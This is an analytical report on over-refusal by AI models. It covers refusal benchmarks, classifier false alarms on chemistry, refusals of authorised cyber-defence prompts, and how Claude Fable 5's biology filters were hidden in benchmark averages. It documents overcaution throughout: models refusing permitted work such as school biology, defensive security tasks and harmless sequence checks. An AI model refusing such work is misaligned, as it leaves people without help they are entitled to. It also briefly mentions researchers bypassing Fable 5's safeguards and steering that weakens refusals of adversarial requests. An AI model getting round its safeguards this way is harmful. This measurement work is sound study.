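The last row comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who tested the same models on all three sets. The models' average refusal rate is more than six times as high on FalseReject as on OR-Bench. This difference mostly reflects how hard each team tried to find prompts that models refuse. The rates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't estimate how often real users get false refusals.

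An average over a test set can hide failures concentrated in one type of question. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of XSTest's 250 safe questions, or 6.4%. Thirteen of those 16 were among the 25 questions about fictional characters' private details, so its full refusal rate for that type was 52%. It fully refused no questions in seven of the ten types.

More recent models still vary widely. Among the 29 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, fully complied with fewer than half of the FalseReject test prompts. DeepSeek-R1, also from early 2025, fully complied with 87.5% and gave at least a cautious partial answer to 99.7%. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, fully or partly answered 60%.

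All three sets sort prompts by wording or by type of harm, and none has a category for ordinary school science, such as the biology questions that Claude Fable 5's filter blocked. XSTest is even narrower, because each prompt is one short English question with no earlier conversation. Röttger and colleagues warn that their test can show that a model has a particular weakness, but not that it is strong in general.

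### Scores that add wrong refusals to wrong answers

Test sets with both safe and unsafe prompts tempt researchers to report one number for the two kinds of mistake. Shen and colleagues do this for XSTest:

error rate = (250/450) × (share of safe prompts refused) + (200/450) × (share of unsafe prompts answered)

The fractions are the shares of safe and unsafe prompts in the set, so the result is the number of mistakes divided by 450. Partial refusals of safe prompts count as mistakes, but partial answers to unsafe ones do not.

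Suppose a model refuses 25 safe prompts and answers 36 unsafe ones. It makes 61 mistakes, for an error rate of 13.6%. After a safety intervention, it refuses 45 safe prompts and answers eight unsafe ones, which makes 53 mistakes and an error rate of 11.8%. The score has improved, although false refusals have nearly doubled. (These counts are invented.)

Something similar may have happened to Qwen3-8B in the paper's results. Shen and colleagues tested Self-Reminder, which adds an instruction to respond responsibly. The model's XSTest error rate improved from 13.6% to 11.9%, but on FalseReject, where every prompt is harmless, the share of prompts that received a useful answer fell from 60.0% to 45.8%. The two sets contain different prompts, so this does not prove that false refusals also rose on XSTest. Still, a reader who saw only the XSTest score would conclude that Self-Reminder had made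 the model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* contains a more extreme case, in which a model got nearly the same overall score before and after safety training, even though it went from answering most prompts to refusing most of them. The score adds the average refusal rate on benign prompts to the average success rate of harmful ones, and lower is better. (The paper describes the score as a mean of the two, but the printed values are sums.) Before safety training, the modified Llama 3 refused 6.5% of benign prompts and complied with 83.4% of harmful ones, for a total of 89.9. After imitation training with general data, it refused 89.6% of benign prompts and complied with 0.5% of harmful ones, for a total of 90.0.

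The XSTest formula also gives one false refusal the same weight as one answer to an unsafe prompt, in traffic where 44% of requests are unsafe. Both the equal weighting and the 44% follow from how many prompts the researchers happened to write.

### Everyday traffic and chemistry

Filters also learn from labelled examples, and Anthropic has published enough figures on one family of filters to compare general traffic with a single subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on requests and replies that a model generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden topics. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They had deliberately prioritized resistance to misuse and called the refusal rate impractical.

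They then built a version aimed only at chemical weapons. To reduce false alarms, they greatly expanded the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds, among other changes. On 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

They also tested the filter on 1,000 conversations about chemistry from the public WildChat collection. The underlying model refused 3.6% of these, and the filter blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The ratio is rough because the two samples come from different services. The conversations were also selected for being about chemistry, not for being harmless, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

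Within chemistry, the false alarms were also concentrated in harder questions. The filter flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the filter was not good enough at chemistry to classify complex technical material accurately.

If questions like those in GPQA made up one in 1,000 conversations on Claude.ai, blocking 26% of them would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.026 percentage points, or about one conversation in the sample of 5,000. The limits that Sharma and colleagues used to set thresholds would not have caught the problem either, because each limit pools all subjects. They allowed an increase of at most 0.5 points on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on OR-Bench, and a false-positive rate of at most 5% on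 single WildChat requests.

Cunningham and colleagues described the successor system in January 2026. Its flag rate was 0.05%, about an eighth of the earlier 0.38 points, although the new figure counts requests and the old one counts conversations. The paper gives no rate for chemistry or any other subject, but it reports that the system's probe, when tested alone, flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifier models did. In the final system, the probe decides which exchanges get a closer look, and its score then has slightly more weight than the second classifier's. The low overall rate benefits most users, but it does not show whether chemists still face the ninefold difference.

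### Refusing the defenders

Computer security has the same problem, because people who defend a network have to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the company Scale AI studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders with permission to do the work. The researchers classified 12.2% of the replies from three models released in 2024 as refusals. The rates were 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

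| Defensive task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The software overcounted refusals. In a sample of 200 replies, it labeled 50% as refusals, while human judges labeled 35%. The differences between tasks are therefore more reliable than the refusal rates.

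The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing a term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Those rates and the overall 12.2% imply that only about one prompt in 20 contained such a term, so these terms cannot explain nearly nine in ten refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from keywords and statements of authorisation together, they got an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. Using a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning, they got 0.83. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts that are close in meaning to attacks, which include many defensive questions.

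Predicting refusals from the type of task also gave an AUC of only 0.57, even though refusal rates ranged from zero to 43.8% across task types. This is probably because few prompts involved the tasks with extreme rates, so those tasks barely affected the pooled score.

Telling the models that the work was authorised did not help. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the defending team, the competition or permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. To check whether those requests were simply riskier, the researchers had a model rewrite them without the statements of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to help write a tool that tries default passwords across a network when the request said it was for a competition try-out, then agreed when the request described a "challenge" instead.

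This is good evidence that wording matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. By the same arithmetic, only about 140 prompts mentioned authorisation, so the fall is around 11 refusals. The researchers also say they rewrote refused prompts, and a refused prompt may succeed by chance on a second attempt. They suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or may resemble the false claims of permission that people use to get round safeguards.

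### How much of the overlap is deliberate

Developers can reply that some of these refusals are intended. A dual-use request can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and its wording often does not reveal which. Even critics of the refusals accept this. Campbell (2026) writes in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary of the study, that a single prompt rarely distinguishes an attacker clearly from a defender. A user's claim to have permission is poor evidence too, since an attacker can make the same claim.

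Röttger and colleagues accept part of this argument. If a model helped with any violent request that mentioned a television show, anyone could get help by mentioning one, so refusing some real scriptwriters may be worthwhile. They consider some exaggerated caution acceptable if it makes a model significantly safer. Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe prompts in the hard set, with a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models.

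Despite that correlation, false refusals added very little safety in some cases. Llama 2 originally came with a standing instruction that emphasised safety. Without it, the model's full refusals of XSTest's safe questions fell from 38% to 14%. It still did not fully answer any of the 200 unsafe questions, though partial refusals of those rose from one to five. In the Anthropic tests, larger filters generally flagged fewer benign chemistry questions than smaller ones while giving the same level of protection, so some of the smaller filters' false alarms were simply errors. Dual use also cannot explain why a model would refuse 96% of school mathematics problems.

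Whether the remaining overlap is acceptable depends partly on how much harm a refusal does. Röttger and colleagues write that exaggerated safety "does not obviously cause harm itself". That seems right for a question about a cartoon character's password, but it is much less convincing for a defender whose network is under attack, because the attacker can use a model without safeguards, as Campbell and colleagues point out.

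Some methods narrow the overlap without trusting the user's word. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained models to recognise when a request has both a safe and an unsafe reading, answer the safe one and explain the concern about the other. This helps when the two readings need different answers, but not when the defender and the attacker need the same information. For those cases, Campbell proposes that authorisation come from the system instead of from a sentence in the prompt. A company could then verify a security team's identity once and apply a more lenient threshold to its requests.

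## How benchmark averages hid blocked science questions: the case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's 2025 filter against chemical weapons mistakenly flagged hard chemistry questions. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5, whose filters deliberately blocked most biology and chemistry requests. The model still ranked first on two combined benchmarks. On one of them, counting every blocked question as a failure lowered its score by only about 0.2 percentage points.

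### The launch and the 5% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards, and at first only a small group of security organisations could use it. Fable 5's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. When a filter flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

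At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8. Both statements can be true if few sessions are about those subjects. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the filters interrupted every one, the overall fallback rate could still be below 5%.

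Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguards on Fable 5, such as steering, was even smaller, at about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of that traffic came from those organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would affect at least 30% of their traffic. Outside testers can't count or exclude the affected answers because they aren't marked.

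### Fallback rates by type of task

Testers saw more fallback than the launch figure suggested, because benchmarks contain more science than ordinary conversations do. Before Fable 5's release, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the tasks that triggered fallback were science questions. On GDPval-AA, its test of realistic professional work, the company recorded fallback on only 2% of tasks.

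The highest rate in the table below comes from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. The newsletter The Batch reported this rate in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| What the rate covers | Share with fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% |
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | about 8% |
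| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects) | 9% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |

The rates differ mainly because the tasks do. Long tasks also give the filters more chances to fire.

Each of these rates covers more than one subject. In the small June test, the filter blocked 43 of 120 questions overall, including all 15 on high-school biology. The test's author is pseudonymous, and 15 questions are too few to support much on their own. But Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, ran a much larger set of tests and reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

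### How testers score a blocked task

In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered blocked questions. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5. Developers who called the model from their own programs got a refusal unless they had turned on fallback.

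A tester can count the fallback model's answers, count blocked tasks as failures, or drop them. Let *r* be the share of tasks the filters block, *a* the main model's success rate on the tasks it completes alone, and *f* the fallback model's success rate on the blocked ones. The three scores are then:

- fallback answers counted: (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *f*
- blocked tasks counted as failures: (1 − *r*) × *a*
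- blocked tasks dropped: *a*

Testers may not notice that they have made this choice. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the free testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute, handles refusals. By default, Inspect scores a refusal like any other answer, typically as zero, so it looks the same as a real failure. Testers can make Inspect raise an error at each refusal, or turn on fallback and record which model answered. But when a fallback model answers, Anthropic's system doesn't report which kind of filter fired, so testers can count the blocked tasks but can't sort them into biology and cybersecurity.

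Vals AI published results for Fable 5 under two of the rules.

| | Fallback answers counted | Blocked tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The gap between the columns is *r* × *f*, the share of all tasks that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. On GPQA Diamond, that gap is 37.6 percentage points, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. If Opus 4.8 answered 93% of the blocked questions correctly, the filters blocked about 40%.

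The 93% score roughly describes what a student using Anthropic's app got, while the 56% score describes what a developer without fallback got. The filters probably did the student little harm on questions of this kind, because Opus 4.8 also answers most of them correctly.

Neither column measures how much better Fable 5 would have done than the fallback model on the blocked questions, which is what a user with fallback loses. Results from Agents' Last Exam allow a rough estimate. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without fallback, it passed 22.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. If Fable 5 would have had the same lead on the blocked tasks, fallback lowered the pass rate on those tasks by about seven percentage points.

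When Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%, and the overall rate was 22.0%. (These figures imply that it took over on about 15% of the scored tasks, well below the reported refusal rate of 35%, so the two probably cover different sets of tasks or runs.)

Measuring the filters' effect directly requires testing the same model with and without them. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, includes one such comparison. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done by typing commands into a computer, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Both use the same underlying model, so Fable 5.1's extra safeguards probably account for most of the five-point difference.

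The same announcement compares two models under different scoring rules. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on tasks where a safeguard intervened, but let an Opus model finish such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the rule change. Anthropic discloses the rules in a note under the table, but not how many tasks they affected.

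### A small weight or no weight at all

The Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points when blocked tasks counted as failures. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that fallback mainly affected GPQA, MMLU Pro, MMMU (university-level questions with images) and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Of these four tests, the index included only Terminal-Bench.

The index at that time averaged results on finance and coding. Vals AI's *Vals Multimodal Index* (2026), which describes a variant of it, gives finance a weight of 2.0 and coding a weight of 1.4, with Terminal-Bench making up a quarter of the coding score. Terminal-Bench's share of the main index was therefore

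(1.4 / 3.4) × 0.25 = 10.3%

If Terminal-Bench caused the whole 0.22-point drop in the average, its own score fell by about 2.1 points, and its small weight in the average diluted that loss to about a tenth of its size.

GPQA was omitted from the index, so its score could have fallen to zero without changing the total. When a drop is only diluted by averaging, readers can still find it by checking the index's component scores, but those don't include an omitted benchmark.

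Both effects appeared again with Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores with Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Opus 5 as fallbacks. It also reports scores that count tasks needing a fallback as failures.

| | Fallback answers counted | Tasks with fallback counted as failures | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% | 1.02 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 5.99 |
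| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% | 0.96 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% | 0.84 |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 12.21 |

By then Vals AI had changed the index. The change log in Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) lists the August version's weights as 8.0 for finance, 5.6 for coding and 1.2 for law. Terminal-Bench was one of three equally weighted coding tests, so it made up 12.6% of the index. Its six-point fall therefore lowered the index by about 0.76 points, roughly three-quarters of the whole drop.

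On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks needed fallback, but this didn't lower the index because the benchmark wasn't part of it. If Vals AI had included SRE Bench with the same weight as Terminal-Bench, its 12-point drop would have lowered the index by another 1.5 points.

Vals AI designed its index to estimate the economic effect of AI in a few sectors, so it can fairly defend leaving out science. The index weights each sector by its share of US economic output, a method the company calls a vast oversimplification. The lack of biology tests doesn't matter to an accountant choosing a model, but it can mislead someone who treats first place on the index as a judgment of the whole model. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 25 November 2026 with 70.06%, a score based on tests of finance, coding, law and tax.

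The Artificial Analysis index includes science questions. A week after Fable 5's launch, the company published the weights for a new version, in which GPQA counts for 6%, Humanity's Last Exam for 12%, and the two parts of AA-Omniscience for 12% together. At that weight, a fall in GPQA like the one Vals AI measured would lower the index by about 2.3 points, ten times the fall in the Vals Index. But Artificial Analysis counted fallback answers, so its published score for Fable 5 didn't include any such fall.

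Three days after launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

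Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model before and after the suspension. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks of professional work, attributes the differences to the new filter.

| Test | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (professional services) | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |

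Observability tasks require the model to find faults in software using the data it produces about its own operation. Nearly all the decline was on these tasks, but the overall APEX-SWE score fell by only about 10 points because the other half of the benchmark consists of integration tasks, where scores barely changed. Fable 5 remained first on the APEX-SWE leaderboard. A tester who ran only APEX-Agents would have concluded that the new filter did not harm users.

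### What happens when testers drop blocked tasks

Dropping blocked tasks seems fair to the model, since the score then reflects only its own work. It also removes every false refusal from the results. The two Vals AI tests of Fable 5.1 with published counts show how much the choice can matter. (The last row of the table follows from the other figures.)

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|
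| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks with fallback | 23 | 195 |
| Score with fallback answers counted | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| Score with those tasks as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% |
| Score with those tasks dropped | 86.5% | 41.8% |

On SRE Bench, the highest of the three scores is almost four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), and 32 of the other 195 ended in a pass (16%). The pass rates may differ because the fallback models are weaker, the blocked tasks are harder, or both.

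SRE Bench also shows that the gap between the first two scores is a poor measure of blocking. The filters intervened on 74% of tasks, but the gap is only 12 points because most tasks with fallback failed anyway. When the fallback model is bad at the work, counting blocked tasks as failures changes the score little, even though these are the tasks where users can least rely on the fallback.

Excluding even a few tasks can change which model scores higher in a close comparison. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on everyday agent tasks. Fable 5 refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished, and Tessl excluded them. On the remaining 917 tasks, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. If the refusals had counted as zeros, Fable 5 would have averaged about 90.3 over all 943 tasks. Opus 4.8 would then have scored higher if it averaged more than about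 32 on the 26 excluded tasks, which is far below its average on the rest. Tessl disclosed the exclusion and called it revealing.

When a filter blocks most questions in a subject, too few answers may remain to compare models. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks 10,552 times on the day of release. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered only seven of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it hard to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 because the samples were smaller and the remaining tasks differed in difficulty.

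Refusals depended heavily on the subject. Fable 5.1 refused nearly every task on the biology of pathogens, including tasks on how microbes become resistant to drugs. It also refused work that is less obviously dangerous, such as studies of how a person's genes influence their response to a medicine. But it never refused a task about model organisms, which are animals commonly studied in laboratories, such as mice and zebrafish. A biology score that pooled all these subjects but left out refused tasks would come largely from safe areas like model organisms.

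The refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a program called Pi, but 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In half of these runs, it had already written at least about 1,900 tokens (short pieces of text) and run four or more commands. A scientist would lose that work unless a fallback model took over.

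Dropping refusals distorts scores for detectors too. *BioFirewall* asked Claude models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, using 482 stand-ins for toxins and 362 harmless sequences. Two of the models often declined to judge.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin stand-ins flagged | 2 | 32 |
| Toxin stand-ins the model declined to judge | 399 | 368 |
| Harmless sequences flagged | 0 | 5 |
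| Harmless sequences the model declined to judge | 136 | 24 |
| Recall with refusals dropped | 2.4% | 28.1% |
| Recall with refusals counted as flags | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| False-positive rate with refusals dropped | 0% | 1.5% |
| False-positive rate with refusals counted as flags | 37.6% | 8.0% |

If each refusal let the sequence through, recall would be 0.4% for Sonnet 5 and 6.6% for Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as flags multiplies Sonnet 5's recall by 35 and Opus 4.8's by three.

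False-positive rates matter more to legitimate users. Sonnet 5's rate is zero when refusals are excluded, but it declined to judge more than a third of the harmless sequences, so a biologist who asked about one of those would have received no answer.

*BioFirewall* reports both conventions and warns against reading too much into the higher recall. A refusal is a response to a policy. Refusals are more common on toxins, but they don't show that the model recognised a toxin. Opus 4.8 declined to judge toxin stand-ins 11.5 times as often as harmless sequences, so dropping its refusals leaves a set with far fewer toxins than the original. The right convention depends on what happens to a refused sequence when the system is in use. If software blocks the sequence, the refusal counts as a flag. If a person must review it, the refusal is neither a flag nor a pass, and testers should report it separately.

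### Why Anthropic started with broad filters

Anthropic knew that the launch filters would frustrate biologists. In its August post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic says it chose to block almost all biology so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 at once, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company had also concluded that the model could give malicious actors biological capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

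Blocking only harmful questions is hard because harmful and beneficial work can look alike. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can describe their work as this kind of research.

These reasons support caution about virology and toxicology, but they are weaker for school biology. Anthropic's update suggests that a better filter could have avoided blocking many school biology questions. The company rewrote the filter's written rules to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the filter on new examples. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The broad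 blocking at launch had mostly given Anthropic time to build this filter.

The 85% is also a pooled figure. The gains went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and classroom biology, and clinicians also got more help. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback, so the rate for a virologist may not have fallen at all. In its September announcement, Anthropic applied the 85% more specifically to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

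Fable 5.1 brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic started letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Requests for penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses, still go to an Opus model. Penetration testers can therefore learn as little from the 60% figure as virologists can from the 85% figure.

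### Access for scientists

Anthropic verifies the identity of professional biologists to give them access to more capable models. In August, it told biology and chemistry researchers that they would be limited to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. This became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users Mythos models with safeguards designed for professional research. When Fable 5.1 came out, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic planned to extend it to others in the US and abroad.

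Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026 and keeps strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for Mythos through the programme, which it had recently expanded.

These identity checks, like the authorisation Campbell proposes for security teams, don't depend on how a request is worded. When verified biologists move to Mythos, Fable's fallback rate falls because its traffic no longer includes the requests they used to have blocked. The filter stays the same for scientists who haven't been admitted or whose employers haven't applied.

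## Lost capabilities after edits to a model's weights or activations

An edit to a model's weights or activations can make answers worse without leaving a record, whereas a filter leaves a record when it blocks a request. The edited model still answers, and the user may not notice that the answer is worse. Testers can find this damage only by comparing the edited model with the original. Researchers usually report an AUROC for the direction they edit, an average benchmark score, or both, but neither reliably shows what a small benign group has lost.

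### Good separation does not make an edit safe

Steering methods often start from a direction in activation space that points from typical benign activations towards typical harmful ones. If *v* is the unit vector in this direction, the score of an activation *h* is its projection onto *v*, *h*·*v*. If every harmful request scores higher than every benign one, the direction has an AUROC of 1.

Steering adds the same direction, scaled as *αv*, to every activation. This moves all of them, including the benign ones, by the same distance, *α*. Every score rises by *α*, so the scores keep their order and the AUROC stays at 1, whether *α* is 0.1 or 100.

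Removing the direction replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, so each activation moves by a distance equal to the size of its score. AUROC ignores the size of the scores, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it can't show how far removal moves a benign activation. The table gives two invented models, both with perfect separation.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
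|---|---|---|
| Benign scores | 0 to 1 | 10 to 11 |
| Harmful scores | 2 to 3 | 12 to 13 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Distance benign activations move when 5*v* is added | 5 | 5 |
| Distance benign activations move when *v* is removed | 0 to 1 | 10 to 11 |

The harm from shifting a model's activations depends on whether later layers use the direction of the shift, so a small shift can change an answer and a large one can do no damage. Evaluators therefore can't judge the damage from the size of the shift and have to run the edited model on benign requests.

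Experiments confirm that detecting a concept and steering a model with it are separate abilities. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 500 concepts, scores them separately. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) used its concepts to compare two lightweight fine-tuning methods, a shift adapter and a LoRA, on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The shift adapter came within 6% of the LoRA at steering the model. At detecting the same concepts, it had an AUC of 0.571, not much better than guessing, while the LoRA had 0.686. *SwordBench* (2026) found a similar mismatch in image models. The methods with the highest AUC did not always find the most accurate directions for steering, and some simpler methods did better on cleaner datasets.

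### Steering only when a detector fires

One remedy is to intervene only on requests that a detector judges harmful. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested a version of this idea on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages that are common online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six rarer ones, such as Sinhala and Yoruba. A direction learned from the ten common languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the six rarer ones, usually with an AUC above 0.85, so the lower refusal rate was not simply due to a failure to represent the harm.

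Their method computes a score *g* for each prompt and compares it with a threshold *τ*, which they set with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. It then edits the activation in one of two ways:

- If *g* > *τ*, replace *h* with *h* + *λv*, which pushes the model towards refusal.
- Otherwise, replace *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which removes the direction.

The strength *λ* is the same for every prompt, so a harmless prompt that scores just above the threshold is pushed as hard as an obviously dangerous one. The share of harmless prompts pushed this way is the detector's false-positive rate at the chosen threshold. As with a filter, a high AUROC does not guarantee that this rate is low.

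Averaged over the three models and six languages, the gate raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 9.8% to 12.7%. The side effects varied much more than that average suggests. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, in the four languages for which Aziz and colleagues also ran a general knowledge test, Global-MMLU.

| Language | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Global-MMLU accuracy |
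|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% to 56.6% | 9.0% to 10.4% | 26.9% to 27.8% |
| Amharic | 4.4% to 32.2% | 5.4% to 10.4% | 26.2% to 26.2% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% to 74.7% | 11.6% to 25.6% | 28.0% to 28.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% to 87.2% | 39.8% to 48.6% | 27.9% to 28.4% |

In Sinhala, refusals of harmless prompts more than doubled, while the knowledge score stayed flat. The knowledge test could hardly have detected damage, because the model started at 28% and guessing gives 25% on four-option questions. The paper nevertheless presents the flat scores as a sign that the model kept its usefulness.

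The harmless prompts that were newly refused tended to lie near the threshold. In Qwen, their average distance from it was 0.34, compared with 0.53 for harmless prompts the model still answered. In Gemma, the distances were 0.35 and 1.12. The exact refusal rates are less certain because a model judged the replies, and it wrongly labeled replies as refusals more often than it missed refusals when checked against human labels.

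A gate can also help legitimate users. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless Yoruba prompts fell from 30.4% to 25.6%, presumably because the method removes the harmfulness direction from prompts it classifies as harmless.

### Three kinds of side effect

Even a steering method that passes two sensible checks can fail a third. Goyal and Daumé call a method specific if it changes only the behaviour it is meant to change, and they divide specificity into three kinds:

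- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it still keeps those related behaviours when the inputs are unusual or adversarial.

The main experiment used steering to reduce false refusals and checked whether the models kept a related behaviour, refusing harmful requests. It tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. One method used the difference between average activations, and another used a classifier's weights. Two learned a vector by training, and the last removed a direction after making it independent of the one for justified refusals. The general check measured fluency and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K.

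Most methods passed that check. On Qwen-7B, for example, four of the five changed the MMLU score by three points or less, but the fifth, a trained steering vector, lowered it by 29. Most also passed the control check. Refusal of ordinary harmful requests did not fall significantly in 16 of the 20 combinations of method and model, and it fell by 7 to 10 points in the other four.

On the third check, steering made the safeguards in all four models less reliable against adversarial requests, even when the training data included examples meant to preserve justified refusals. Goyal and Daumé explain that some harmful requests produce activations similar to those of harmless ones, so steering a model towards answering the harmless requests also steers it towards answering those harmful ones.

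A second experiment steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models kept their general abilities and could still answer from memory when given no text, but irrelevant text misled them more often than before.

With the trained steering vector, Llama-8B answered four percentage points more of the benign prompts in PHTest, the set of risky-looking prompts used to train the vector. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, however, the share of benign prompts it answered fell from 43% to 22%. A developer who tested only on PHTest would have concluded that the edit reduced false refusals.

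None of these checks separated the MMLU questions by subject. An overall score that stays within three points could hide a small loss in every subject or a collapse in one.

### How gains hide losses

A pooled score may barely change because the harmed group is small, as Claude Fable 5's benchmark results showed. Edits can also hide harm in a second way, because an edited model may answer some questions correctly that it used to get wrong, through luck or real improvement, and these gains can offset its losses. A filter that refuses questions can only lower the score.

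Let *L* be the number of right answers an edit loses and *G* the number it gains, on a test with *N* questions. Then

change in accuracy = (*G* − *L*) / *N*

share of questions whose mark changes = (*G* + *L*) / *N*

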